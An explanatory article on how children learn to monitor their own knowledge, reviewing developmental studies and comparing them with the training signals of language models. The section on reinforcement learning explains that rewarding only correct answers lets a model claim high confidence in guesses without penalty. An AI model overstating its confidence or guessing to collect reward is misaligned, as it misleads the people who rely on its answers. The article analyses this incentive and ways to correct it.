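# How children learn to monitor their own knowledge, and what that implies for training signals

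## What does it mean to monitor one's own knowledge, and what would count as a training counterpart?

Metacognitive monitoring means judging one's own knowledge, including how likely an answer is to be right, where a memory came from, and whether one has enough information to answer. The developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the words "metamemory" and "metacognition" in the 1970s. Psychologists have since traced the ability from infancy into the school years and found that it improves with age. Since about 2023, artificial intelligence researchers have applied these terms to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which also give wrong answers very confidently. Children learn to notice their own ignorance through some mix of correction, mistakes that have consequences, growing up, and talking with other people. It is not obvious how much of that mix a language model's training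 provides.

### Three judgments about one's grounds

Kolloff, Ger and Roebers (2025, *The role of metacognitive experience*) imagine a six-year-old, Alex, whose mother asks him to fetch the sugar for her cookies. He doesn't know which jar holds sugar but pours one into the bowl anyway, and it turns out to be salt. Alex needed uncertainty monitoring, the part of metacognitive monitoring that involves noticing doubt about a particular answer or memory.

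Source monitoring means identifying how one came by a memory or belief. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone trying to decide whether she took her medication or only thought about taking it. Memories don't come labelled with their origin. *Monitoring what is real* summarises an account in which people infer the origin from a memory's features, so that a news story remembered as sound without pictures probably came from the radio. Experimenters usually give children a simpler task, asking whether they saw something, heard it or worked it out from a clue. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* notes that offering those options helps younger children more than just asking "How do you know?"

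Selective trust is a preference for the testimony of some informants over others, where an informant can be a person, a text or a machine. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (Baer, Malik and Odic, 2021) gives the example of a child who discounts a sibling's claim that the moon is made of cheese and believes the teacher instead. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment, in which a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Preschoolers then tend to accept new information from the accurate person.

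These belong together because each is a judgment about how good one's grounds are for believing something. In practice they also depend on one another. When someone contradicts a child, she has to decide whether to change her mind, and *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* argues that she should decide better if she can compare the source of her own belief with the source of the new claim. Dautriche, Goupil and colleagues (2021), in *Knowing How You Know*, found something like this in toddlers of about two and a half. A woman on video taught them two invented words and afterwards named ordinary objects, correctly for some toddlers and incorrectly for others, such as by calling a ball a dog. The toddlers who heard her name objects incorrectly were less likely to stand by the words she had taught them. To do this, they had to connect what they had learned with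 its source, judge that source, and become less committed to what they had learned.

The three abilities share a subject, but that does not make them a single skill. Baer and colleagues expected that children who could tell which of their own answers was more likely to be right would also be good at picking the more accurate of two other people. They ran four experiments with 374 children aged four to seven, and both tasks involved comparing the sizes of shapes. With age held constant, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.07, and the data favoured "no relation" over "some relation" by factors of roughly 3.6 to 5.7. One of the four experiments did find a correlation, but a larger repeat failed to reproduce it. Some children may have divided their choices between the two people out of fairness, which would hide a real link. Even so, it seems unsafe to assume that improving one of these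 abilities improves the others, in a child or in a model.

### Monitoring is separate from control

Alex's cookies could have gone wrong because he felt no doubt about the jar, or because he felt doubt and poured anyway. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, supplied the standard way to distinguish these failures. They divide thinking into an object level, which remembers or solves problems, and a meta level, which holds a running model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an activity. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. You learn nothing about the other end of the line by speaking, so control cannot substitute for monitoring.

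Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would get it right on the test. They then recalled 49% of the items. We can't tell from this score whether the students felt sure and were mistaken, which is a failure of monitoring, or got tired and stopped before they felt sure, which is a failure of control.

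Research on preschoolers and research on language models both make the same distinction. *Feeling Uncertain and Acting on It During the Preschool Years* refers to uncertainty monitoring and uncertainty control. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes studies in which a model's internal activity held information about whether the model would succeed at a task, but its behaviour did not adapt. In one case, the model needed outside help to act on this information. Researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, and used its output to improve the model's decisions about when to call on an outside tool.

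A language model's statement of how sure it is may be unreliable. Nelson and Narens faced a similar problem with people, since introspection had a poor reputation in psychology. They treated a person as an imperfect measuring instrument. A specialist in optics examines a telescope to learn where its image is faithful and where it distorts, and confidence reports can be examined in the same way. A statement of "90% sure" from a six-year-old or a language model can be treated as behaviour and compared with how often the answer is right, without settling what either of them feels.

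### Measuring it: bias, discrimination and calibration

Suppose a child answers ten questions and gets four right. She says she is 90% sure of each right answer and 80% sure of each wrong one. Her average confidence is (4 × 0.90 + 6 × 0.80) / 10 = 0.84, and her accuracy is 0.40.

Bias is average confidence minus average accuracy, here 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.44. A positive value means overconfidence. Discrimination is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones, here 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

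Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, measured at each confidence level. When this child says 90%, she is always right, a gap of 0.10. When she says 80%, she is never right, a gap of 0.80. Weighting the gaps by the number of answers gives 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.52. Language-model researchers call this figure the expected calibration error (ECE). It is larger than the bias because it adds her slight underconfidence on four answers to her large overconfidence on the other six, while the bias lets the first partly offset the second.

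Now take a second child who also gets four right but says "40%" every time.

| | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average confidence | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Bias | 0.44 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.52 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The second child is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. The first child is very poorly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could separate her right answers from her wrong ones without a mistake, by keeping those rated 90 and discarding those rated 80. The last row shows this difference using AUROC, a common measure in model studies. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The same ten answers can therefore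 have a discrimination of 0.10 and an AUROC of 1.0, so a child study that reports discrimination can't be compared directly with a model study that reports AUROC.

Real kindergartners are much like the first child, but noisier. Kolloff and colleagues taught Swiss children, with an average age of 6.4, the meanings of sixteen Japanese characters. The children then picked each meaning from four pictures and rated how sure they were on a seven-step thermometer, from cold blue to hot red. Before any training in monitoring, one group of 71 children got 36% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their average rating was 5.42 for right answers and 4.99 for wrong ones. If the seven steps run evenly from 0 to 100%, they were about 74% sure when right and 67% sure when wrong. Their discrimination was therefore around 0.07, and their bias was 0.35.

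All of these measures depend on how hard the test is, which makes it difficult to compare a child on one task with a model on another. Liu and colleagues favour a correction called the M-ratio. It compares how well a learner's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it could, given the learner's performance on the task. A value of 1 means that confidence separates them as well as that performance allows. In one study they cite, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in exactly opposite order. How the question is asked also matters. In another study they review, models rating their confidence from 0 to 100 used just three numbers for more than three quarters of their answers, and a 0-to-20 scale gave more informative ratings.

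### How a language model is trained, and what each stage carries about its errors

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns text into a prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides building a model into pre-training, which gives it broad knowledge, and post-training, which refines it through fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning.

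In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment) at each point. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Every word therefore provides information about misplaced certainty, but only in predicting what other people wrote. This stage doesn't compare the model's own claims with the facts. If a web page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" counts as the correct next word even though the claim is false.

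Supervised fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. These examples ordinarily don't include the model's own mistakes, so the model learns to reproduce the answers of someone who knew, quite possibly along with the assured tone, even on questions it would have got wrong. Liu and colleagues list several likely causes of overconfidence, including datasets that rarely contain failure and uncertainty. Developers can add the model's mistakes deliberately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that collects a model's own answers, right and wrong, and attaches a target confidence to each, with lower targets guiding the model to express doubt about its errors. The model learns the confidence statements from all the answers but the reasoning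 only from the correct ones, since otherwise it would learn to reproduce its own bad solutions.

Reinforcement learning is the stage where the model's own errors routinely become part of training. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In one version, the score reflects which answers people prefer, so it tracks truth only as far as those people can recognize it. In another, common for mathematics and code, a program checks whether the final answer is right.

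Checking only whether an answer is right gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model states a confidence *c* when its real chance of being right is *p*. Its expected reward is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, whatever the value of *c*. It can therefore claim 99% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right without losing any reward. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with one chance in ten of being right earns 0.1 on average. As Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, rewarding correctness alone can therefore encourage guessing. Developers can change these incentives by scoring the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, or by giving wrong answers a lower reward than abstentions.

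The effect of all this on a finished model's monitoring is unsettled. Liu and colleagues cite one comparison of Llama 3 models before and after post-training, in which the M-ratio fell slightly, most visibly on science questions.

### What would count as a counterpart

An ingredient of children's learning has a training counterpart if some training signal carries the same information, arrives where the learner can use it, and has been shown to change the same measure.

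To count as a counterpart, a training signal has to carry fairly closely the same information as the feedback children receive. Kolloff and colleagues gave one group of children performance feedback, which told them only whether each answer was right. Another group also received metacognitive feedback, which told them whether their confidence had fitted the outcome. Children showed their confidence by choosing one of four smiley faces, and each answer could be right or wrong, so there were eight different messages. A binary reward carries only the performance feedback. The confidence targets in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* come much closer to what the second group heard.

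Information must also reach the learner in a form the learner can use. A child who hears "no, that's salt" can think about the correction. During ordinary training, a model gets no such message; an algorithm changes its weights, and the change can only affect what the model actually produced. If an answer contained no statement of confidence, even an accurate reward for that answer doesn't directly train such statements. Similarly, a developer may know which website each training document came from, but if the text reaches the model without the address, the model has no direct way to learn which sites to believe.

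Higher accuracy is not enough to show that training has moved the same measure, and even lower bias can mislead. Suppose the first child above studies until she gets eight of the ten right, but still says 90% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. Her average confidence is now 0.88, and her bias has fallen from 0.44 to 0.08. Her discrimination is still 0.10, so although she knows more, she is no better at telling when she doesn't know an answer.

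An experiment also has to show that any gains came from the information in the feedback rather than the practice that accompanied it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, included a run with random rewards. Accuracy in that run rose by only 0.65 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the gains under the real reward came from the information it conveyed. In the Swiss study, the control children played a different game without memory tasks or confidence ratings, so comparing the two feedback groups with each other is more informative than comparing them with the controls.

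An ingredient can meet all, some or none of these conditions. A binary reward plainly meets the first for performance feedback, but only experiments can show whether it meets the others. Maturation cannot meet even the first, because brain growth is not a signal. Any similarity would have to be in the model's size or design.

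## When do children first show that they know they do not know?

Children first show that they know they do not know at ages ranging from under two to about six, depending on the task. Some toddlers who can barely talk will turn to a parent for help when they have forgotten where a toy is. Asked whether they know which of two toys is in a closed box, many five-year-olds insist that they do, when they can only be guessing. Psychologists traditionally relied on such questions and concluded that monitoring begins late. Younger children have since succeeded at tasks that need little language, but researchers disagree about whether these tasks measure the same ability.

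### Asking for help at 20 months

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, tested 80 infants aged about 20 months. The experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, kept both boxes behind a curtain for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and then asked the infant to point to where the toy was. An infant who pointed to the right box got the toy, and one who pointed to the wrong box found it empty. On some trials the curtain blocked the infant's view while the experimenter hid the toy, so the infant could not know where it was.

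Half of the infants learned beforehand that they could also turn to their parent for help. In two practice trials, the experimenter hid the toy out of the infant's sight, ignored the infant's pointing and asked the parent where the toy was. The parent waited for the infant to make eye contact and then pushed the right box forward. The control infants had similar practice, but the experimenter pushed the box forward and the parent never helped.

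When they pointed, infants in the help group chose the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the controls and 50% for guessing. Asking for help at random would not have changed their accuracy, because it would have replaced right and wrong choices alike. As a share of all trials, the help group made fewer wrong choices than the controls and about as many right ones, so their requests mostly replaced mistakes. They also asked more often when they hadn't seen the toy hidden, and, when they had seen it, more often after longer delays. The help group was still more accurate than the controls on trials where they had seen the toy hidden (69% against 57%), so they hadn't simply learned to ask whenever it disappeared behind the curtain.

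Fourteen of the 40 infants in the help group never asked for help, and they were right 56% of the time, like the controls. Goupil and colleagues suggest that these infants may have felt sure of themselves or may not have understood the task. The analysis leaves out another 51 infants, 21 of whom failed to point to a box during practice. The experiment therefore shows that some 20-month-olds can use help selectively once someone has shown them how. Fifteen control infants also sometimes looked toward their parents, but no more often on hard trials. Two practice trials could hardly have taught infants to sense which memories were weak, so the trials more likely taught them to act on a sense they already had.

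### Declining a hard choice

Psychologists had already studied uncertainty in monkeys, which can't describe their doubts, by giving them a difficult discrimination task with a third response that skipped the trial. The monkeys used it mainly when they were likely to make a mistake. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (Beran, Decker and colleagues, 2012) adapted this method into a birthday party game. Children saw presents on a screen in 20 shades from blue to pink, and had to give the bluer ones to a boy mouse and the pinker ones to a girl mouse. If they didn't know, they could give the present to a Helper, who passed it to the right mouse. Every fifth present earned a sticker, whether or not the child had sorted it correctly, so using the Helper brought no extra reward.

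The 17 children in the analysis, from a group averaging four and a half years, completed about 76 trials each. They made the most mistakes, and called on the Helper most, on the shades near the middle. Across the 20 shades, children's accuracy correlated at −0.49 with how often they asked for help. They were less precise than adults or monkeys, asking for help across roughly the middle third of the range rather than only on the hardest shades.

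In one respect this is weaker evidence of monitoring than the infant study, because a child could use either of two strategies without noticing any doubt. A happy or sad face followed every answer, so over 76 trials she could learn which shades tended to bring sad faces. She could also treat purplish presents as a third kind that belonged to the Helper.

Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, tested 82 children without giving them feedback. The children saw heavily pixelated pictures of familiar things, such as a cat or a car. They pressed a green button and named the picture if they knew what it was, or pressed a red button to skip it. Afterwards they had to try to name every picture, including the ones they had skipped. They named 71% of the accepted pictures correctly but only 7% of the skipped ones,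 and three-year-olds distinguished pictures they could name from those they couldn't as well as five-year-olds did.

That is a very large gap, but the task may have made monitoring easy. A child who can't make out a picture often can't think of a name for it, and she can press the red button for that reason alone. Monitoring is harder when a wrong answer does come to mind, and here the children did less well, giving wrong answers for 29% of the pictures they had accepted.

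### Rating confidence and hiding doubtful answers

A child who must choose between two pictures always has an answer, so she has to judge how good it is. Hembacher and Ghetti (2014) gave 81 children aged three to five such a task in *Don't Look at My Answer*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Can Reflect on What They Don't Know* describes the procedure. Children looked at drawings, half of them once and half twice. They then saw pairs of one old and one new drawing and picked the old one. After each choice, they rated their confidence by pointing to a picture of a child looking unsure, fairly sure or very sure. Then they put their answer into one of two boxes. The experimenter would check the answers in one box for a prize and would not look at those in the other. The researchers used the rating to measure monitoring and the choice of box to measure control.

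In Hembacher and Ghetti's study, four- and five-year-olds were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, and less confident about drawings they had seen once than about drawings they had seen twice. They hid the answers they were least sure of, which raised the accuracy of those they submitted. Three-year-olds' confidence ratings didn't differ between right and wrong answers, but among their correct answers, they too hid the ones they had rated lowest. Hembacher and Ghetti concluded that children connect uncertainty with decisions before they can monitor the accuracy of their memories.

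Winsor, Flowe and colleagues (2021) later re-analysed the data in *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative*. To learn how far to trust children as witnesses, they asked how often a child is right when she says she is sure, which discrimination alone doesn't measure.

| Age | Correct when confidence was low | Correct when confidence was high |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 84% | about 84% |
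| 4 | 68% | 86% |
| 5 | 69% | about 93% |

A listener can learn a good deal about whether a five-year-old's answer is right from the child's confidence rating, but almost nothing from a three-year-old's. Weak memory can't explain the difference, because the three-year-olds usually answered correctly.

The re-analysis is compatible with Hembacher and Ghetti's finding, but it limits what that finding can mean. A three-year-old who points to the unsure face and then hides her answer is being consistent, but hiding it doesn't improve her score, because her unsure answers are correct as often as her sure ones. She may feel a real doubt that has little to do with accuracy, or she may dislike a particular drawing and express this in both responses. In Nelson and Narens's terms, her control follows her report, but her report contains little information about her memory.

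Three-year-olds may be better at judging their certainty about what they see than about what they remember. *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring* (2021) reports that children's confidence ratings begin to separate right answers from wrong ones at age three for perception and at four or five for memory. UC Davis' *'I don't want to pick!' Preschoolers know when they aren't sure* also reported that children as young as three could use uncertainty to guide their decisions. According to Bernard and colleagues, the children in that experiment identified degraded drawings after practising with the confidence scale and getting feedback on it. Later work with a similar task was less encouraging.

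### What does the early behaviour show?

Monitoring may begin as a practical skill, which could explain the gap between toddlers' actions and three-year-olds' ratings. A feeling of difficulty leads the child to seek help or skip a choice, without her having to think of herself as not knowing. Psychologists call this procedural or implicit metacognition. In explicit metacognition, the child represents her own ignorance and can report it.

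Eye-tracking data give this account some support. Paulus, Proust and Sodian (2013), in *Examining implicit metacognition in 3.5-year-old children*, taught children pairs of items and then tested their memory. The children's confidence ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't. But when they were right, they looked longer at the high-confidence end of the scale, and their pupils widened.

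Sceptics think that simpler processes could produce the same behaviour. Critics of the animal experiments argue that an animal will learn to avoid hard trials if they bring fewer rewards, just as it learns to avoid anything else that is poorly rewarded. The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests instead that the child weighs the risk of each option and takes the safer one without thinking about her own mind. The dispute also matters for language models, because developers can easily reward success and provide a safe way out, and a model might learn from this to avoid certain kinds of question without estimating its own knowledge.

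Goupil and colleagues reply that their infants had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and didn't ask for help more often as the session went on, so they had little chance to learn from rewards. This is a good argument that the infants didn't learn to ask during the experiment. But they could have learned at home, where a 20-month-old has often been stuck on something and found that looking at a parent helps. The small number of trials also doesn't count against Carruthers's explanation.

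Bernard and colleagues tested whether skipping a hard picture depends on understanding minds. They gave the same children false-belief tasks, such as predicting that someone will look for an object where she left it rather than where it is now. Scores rose from 35% at age three to 75% at age five, while the ability to skip the right pictures stayed level, and the correlation between the two was only 0.08. This counts against the idea that children need a concept of belief to opt out sensibly. It doesn't distinguish procedural metacognition from risk appraisal, since neither requires such a concept.

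Leckey, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' visual exploration during decisions predicts uncertainty monitoring 1 year later*, followed toddlers over time to test whether early behaviour is the beginning of monitoring. If it is, toddlers who show more of it should become better at judging their own answers, which the risk account gives no particular reason to expect. They showed 183 toddlers, averaging 29 months, pairs of partly covered pictures and asked them to find one, such as the elephant. They used an eye tracker to count how often each toddler looked back and forth between the pictures. About a year later, 159 of the children returned for a similar task with degraded drawings and rated their confidence on a three-point scale.

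Toddlers who had looked back and forth more showed better monitoring a year later, meaning a larger gap between their confidence on right and wrong answers. The standardized effect was 0.18, so a toddler one standard deviation above average in looking back and forth scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in monitoring, other things being equal. Response time at age two did not predict later monitoring, and neither did parents' reports of how often their toddler said "I don't know."

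This effect is small, and the group as a whole had hardly begun to show the ability. At three and a half, the children's confidence in right and wrong answers differed by an average of 0.01 points on the three-point scale. Leckey and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found monitoring at this age and suggest that their own sample was younger and more diverse. They also doubt that the toddlers' glances are themselves metacognitive. They think comparing the options may give a child repeated experience of easy and hard decisions, from which she later learns to recognize her own uncertainty.

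Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti (2025), in *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring*, found a somewhat larger effect, 0.25, when toddlers had to pick out a picture they had seen before. Looking back and forth predicted nothing when toddlers watched the pictures without having to choose, so restless eye movements or a general interest in pictures are less likely to explain the result. The two samples are so similar in size, age and questionnaire scores that they probably contain mostly the same children, so the second result is not an independent replication. An experiment that encouraged some toddlers to compare the options, and then followed them for a year, would be a much better test of whether comparing helps.

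### Claiming to know what one can only guess

Five-year-olds can do well on confidence scales and still fail a seemingly simple question about what they know. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape From Metaignorance*, gave 92 children aged about three to seven three versions of a hiding game. In one, the child saw which toy went into a box. In another, the experimenter hid a toy the child had never seen. In the third, the child saw two toys and knew one was in the box, but not which. Each time, the experimenter asked the child whether she knew which toy was inside or did not know.

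Among the youngest children, 97% said they did not know which toy was hidden when they had never seen it, but only 22% did when they had seen two possible toys. In the two-toy case, 30% of all children under six admitted they did not know, compared with 94% of six- and seven-year-olds. The experimenter asked children who claimed to know whether they really knew or were just guessing, and only 5 of 45 children under six changed their answer. The children can't simply have wanted to look clever, because then they would also have claimed to know about the unseen toy.

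Rohwer and colleagues considered two explanations. Young children might judge how likely they are to be wrong and treat a one-in-two chance as good enough, or they might only notice whether a plausible answer comes to mind easily and mistake this feeling of competence for knowledge. The researchers showed another 101 children two, three, five or ten toys before hiding one. With ten toys, a guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so children who judge risk should be much readier to admit ignorance than with two. The number of toys made no reliable difference at any age, which favours the second explanation.

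A yes-or-no question might hide a degree of doubt, but ratings of certainty give similar results. Rohwer and colleagues cite a study by Bradford Pillow in which five-year-olds guessed the colour of a hidden ball after seeing two balls of different colours. They were 77% certain of a guess that had a 50% chance of being right. The same children were only 16% certain about the names of unfamiliar objects, so they could use the scale to express doubt when they had no answer in mind.

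These results also count against a simple version of Carruthers's explanation of the toddler studies. If children can sense the risk of a mistake well from an early age, it is odd that five-year-olds ignore the difference between two toys and ten. But perhaps they do sense the risk and don't take it into account when someone asks what they know.

Whether young children show that they don't know something seems to depend on how an adult asks. In *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* (2016), three- and four-year-olds had the chance to tell an adult what was in a box that he couldn't see. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026) reports that the children were less willing to inform him when they had only partial knowledge, and that they made more gestures of uncertainty. When the experimenter then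 asked them directly, the same children claimed to know.

Meyer and colleagues suspected that children find it odd when an adult who hid the toy asks whether they know which toy it is. In their version, a partner who had to name a hidden animal to win a sticker asked the child for help. The child knew the three possible animals but could see only a blur through a window. Three-year-olds said they didn't know on 81% of these trials, and on 63% when an opaque wall replaced the window. They rarely said this when they could see the animal clearly.

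This shows that three-year-olds can put partial ignorance into words, but it doesn't show that having a partner helps them do so. When the experimenter asked the question herself, with no partner, three-year-olds admitted ignorance on about 45% of trials, compared with 22% in Rohwer's experiment. That rate was not statistically different from the rate in the matching version with a partner. Other changes may have helped, such as a warm-up in which children learned that it was fine not to know. Five-year-olds with a partner admitted ignorance on only 61% of blurry-window trials, fewer than the three-year-olds, so these questions probably measure willingness to admit ignorance as well as awareness of it.

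### Sure more often when right, and still too sure

From about four, children's confidence is usually higher on right answers than on wrong ones, although the difference is often small. Winsor and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which children said whether they had already seen a number on a card, and whether they were sure. Children aged four to seven were right 80% of the time when sure and 67% when not sure. For eight- and nine-year-olds, the figures were 82% and 33%, so "not sure" was a much better sign of a wrong answer in the older children.

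Even this modest ability can disappear on harder tasks. Winsor and colleagues showed 2,205 children a short video of a man and then asked them to find him in a police-style lineup. Confidence strongly predicted accuracy from age ten, but the relationship was only beginning to emerge at seven. At ages four to six, however, children who correctly identified the man explored the faces on the screen differently from those who picked the wrong person, so behaviour again indicated accuracy when confidence ratings did not.

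Young children also overestimate how well they will do and how well they have done. *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring* reviews evidence that preschoolers stay overconfident over several rounds of testing, while older children and adults often become underconfident after one round of study and testing. How overconfident children are depends on the task. The five-year-olds who recognized drawings were right about 93% of the time when most sure, which leaves little room for overconfidence. On the much harder Japanese characters, the overconfidence of Kolloff and colleagues' Swiss kindergartners was about five times the difference between their confidence on right answers and on wrong ones.

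## What clues do children use to judge their own answers, and do trained models use the same ones?

Children judge their answers partly by how quickly those answers came. Speed is a fairly good guide, because quick answers are more often right. Language models trained to predict their own accuracy use a related clue, which is how strongly they favour one answer over the others. Both clues can mislead, because a wrong answer can also come quickly or be strongly favoured.

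### Inferring accuracy from the experience of answering

Psychologists once thought that people who feel sure of an answer have found it in their memory. They proposed an internal monitor that detects whether a memory is present and how strong it is, and thought confidence depended on what the monitor detects. Koriat (2012) calls this the direct-access approach in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*.

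Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, argues that people can't compare a memory with the facts, so they judge their answers by signs that usually accompany a right one. Most researchers on metacognition now agree with this view, which is called cue utilisation. Some of the signs are beliefs, such as "I'm good at geography." Others come from the experience of answering, including how long it took, how hard it felt and how much came to mind.

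Koriat thinks experience matters more than belief when people judge their own knowledge. In one experiment, college students studying word pairs predicted they would remember about as many whether they expected a test immediately or a year later. They surely knew that people forget, but they didn't use this knowledge in their predictions. In another, people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident in it than people who had to list one, presumably because the extra reasons were hard to find.

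A clue helps a learner judge an answer only if it predicts whether the answer is right and the learner uses it. Researchers therefore measure whether confidence follows the clue (cue utilisation), whether the clue predicts accuracy (cue validity), and whether confidence predicts accuracy as a result. A child's confidence can mislead her because she ignores a good clue or because she relies on one that doesn't predict her accuracy.

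### Speed as a clue between three and eleven

Lyons and Ghetti (2011) gave 74 children aged three to five two identification tasks, one perceptual and one involving words, and asked whether they were certain of each answer. Even the three-year-olds were certain more often when they were right than when they were wrong, and this difference was larger in older children. The three-year-olds seemed to rely mainly on how long they had taken to respond, while the four- and five-year-olds did not.

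When a three-year-old says she is sure, she may mean little more than that the answer came quickly. This would fit Rohwer and colleagues' suggestion that children who claimed to know which of two toys was in a box had mistaken the ease of answering for knowledge.

School-age children use speed too. The fullest evidence comes from Koriat and Ackerman (2010), in *Choice latency as a cue for children’s subjective confidence*. They tested 60 Israeli children, 20 from each of three grades, with average ages of about 8, 9 and 11. Each child answered 40 general-knowledge questions on a laptop by choosing between two answers, then rated her confidence on a hot–cold scale. The computer recorded how long she took to choose after the two options appeared.

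| | Second grade | Third grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to choose | 10.1 s | 7.9 s | 4.5 s |
| Answers right | 74% | 79% | 85% |
| Correlation of time with confidence | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| Correlation of time with accuracy | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.65 |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

These correlations are gammas, which run from −1 to 1. The last one is calculated for a given child from every pair of one right and one wrong answer, leaving out ties, where she was equally confident in both. It is the share of the remaining pairs in which she was more confident in the right answer minus the share in which she was more confident in the wrong one. If there are no ties, a gamma of 0.48 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74, and a gamma of 0.74 to an AUROC of 0.87.

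All but one of the 60 children were less confident when they had taken longer to answer. This relationship grew stronger with age, but speed also became a better guide to whether an answer was right, so the youngest children weren't necessarily neglecting a good source of information when they relied on it less.

Speed explains most of the difference between the age groups but little of the children's ability to judge their own answers. By a different measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 in second grade and 0.45 in fifth grade. After Koriat and Ackerman removed the part that choice time could account for, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.33. The gap between the grades shrank from 0.13 to 0.04, but even the fifth graders kept nearly three quarters of their correlation, so they must have been using other clues as well.

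These correlations also can't prove that taking longer makes a child less sure, since a hard question could slow her down and lower her confidence separately. Koriat and Ackerman cite better evidence of cause from an experiment in which adults who had seen possible answers beforehand gave those answers faster and with more confidence. Even so, the clue may be the effort of deciding rather than the time itself.

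Children also act on this clue. In a second experiment, 20 second graders won a point for each right answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and could withhold any answer without penalty. Six submitted everything. The other 14 mostly withheld the answers they felt least sure about, and 77% of the answers they submitted were right, compared with 59% of those they withheld. In a third experiment, the researchers didn't ask about confidence, in case rating an answer influenced the decision to submit it. Children still withheld more of their slow answers, and fifth graders did this much more consistently than second graders.

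Withholding some answers made the ones the second graders submitted more accurate, but it probably lowered their scores. An answer with a 59% chance of being right gains 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 points on average, and even a blind guess between two options averages zero points. The children could tell which answers were less likely to be right, but they required too much confidence before submitting one.

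### How reliance on speed changes over time

Children in different grades may differ in more than age, so Roebers, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *The role of children’s metacognitive experiences for cue utilization and monitoring accuracy*, followed the same children, aged about 8 and 10 at the start. They tested them three times in one year, across two school years, recording how long the children took to choose each answer in a recognition test and how confident they were in it. The younger children came to rely more on speed when judging their confidence and, according to Kolloff and colleagues' summary of the results, gradually caught up with the older ones. The older children's reliance on speed didn't increase, but their monitoring still improved, so something other than heavier use of this clue was helping them. Children who made more use of speed also improved more in recognition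 memory.

In these studies, three-year-olds rely on speed, four- and five-year-olds apparently don't, and reliance grows again between about eight and ten. The tasks differ a great deal, which may fully explain this uneven pattern. It is also possible that three-year-olds rely on speed because they have little else to go on, while older children have several clues and must learn how much weight to give speed. Only a study that used the same task with children from three to ten could settle this.

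Koriat and Ackerman suggest that children learn how well speed indicates a correct answer from the results of many everyday tasks, without noticing that they are learning it. In one experiment they cite, children predicted that they would better remember items they had learned in fewer attempts, but they didn't express this belief when asked. Adults can relearn such a clue, since training in another cited experiment reversed how people interpreted the ease of processing something. If Koriat and Ackerman are right, children learn to use speed from ordinary feedback about success and failure. Kolloff and colleagues recorded response times in their training study partly to find out whether kindergartners could learn to use this clue.

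### Confidence as a forecast of giving the same answer again

In Koriat's self-consistency model, speed works as a clue because it reflects how much the considerations behind an answer agree. A person choosing between two answers calls to mind a handful of considerations, including facts, associations and hunches, each of which favours one answer. She chooses the answer that most of them favour, and the more they agree, the more confident she is. If the first few all favour the same answer, she stops looking and answers quickly.

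If 70% of the considerations people might think of favour answer A, and each person thinks of seven at random, about 87% of people will choose A. About a third of people will think of six or seven considerations that favour A, but only 0.4% will think of six or seven that favour B. Most people who choose B will therefore have only a narrow majority of considerations in its favour, and should feel less sure. People's confidence is an estimate of how likely they are to give the same answer again, although they take it to be about whether the answer is true.

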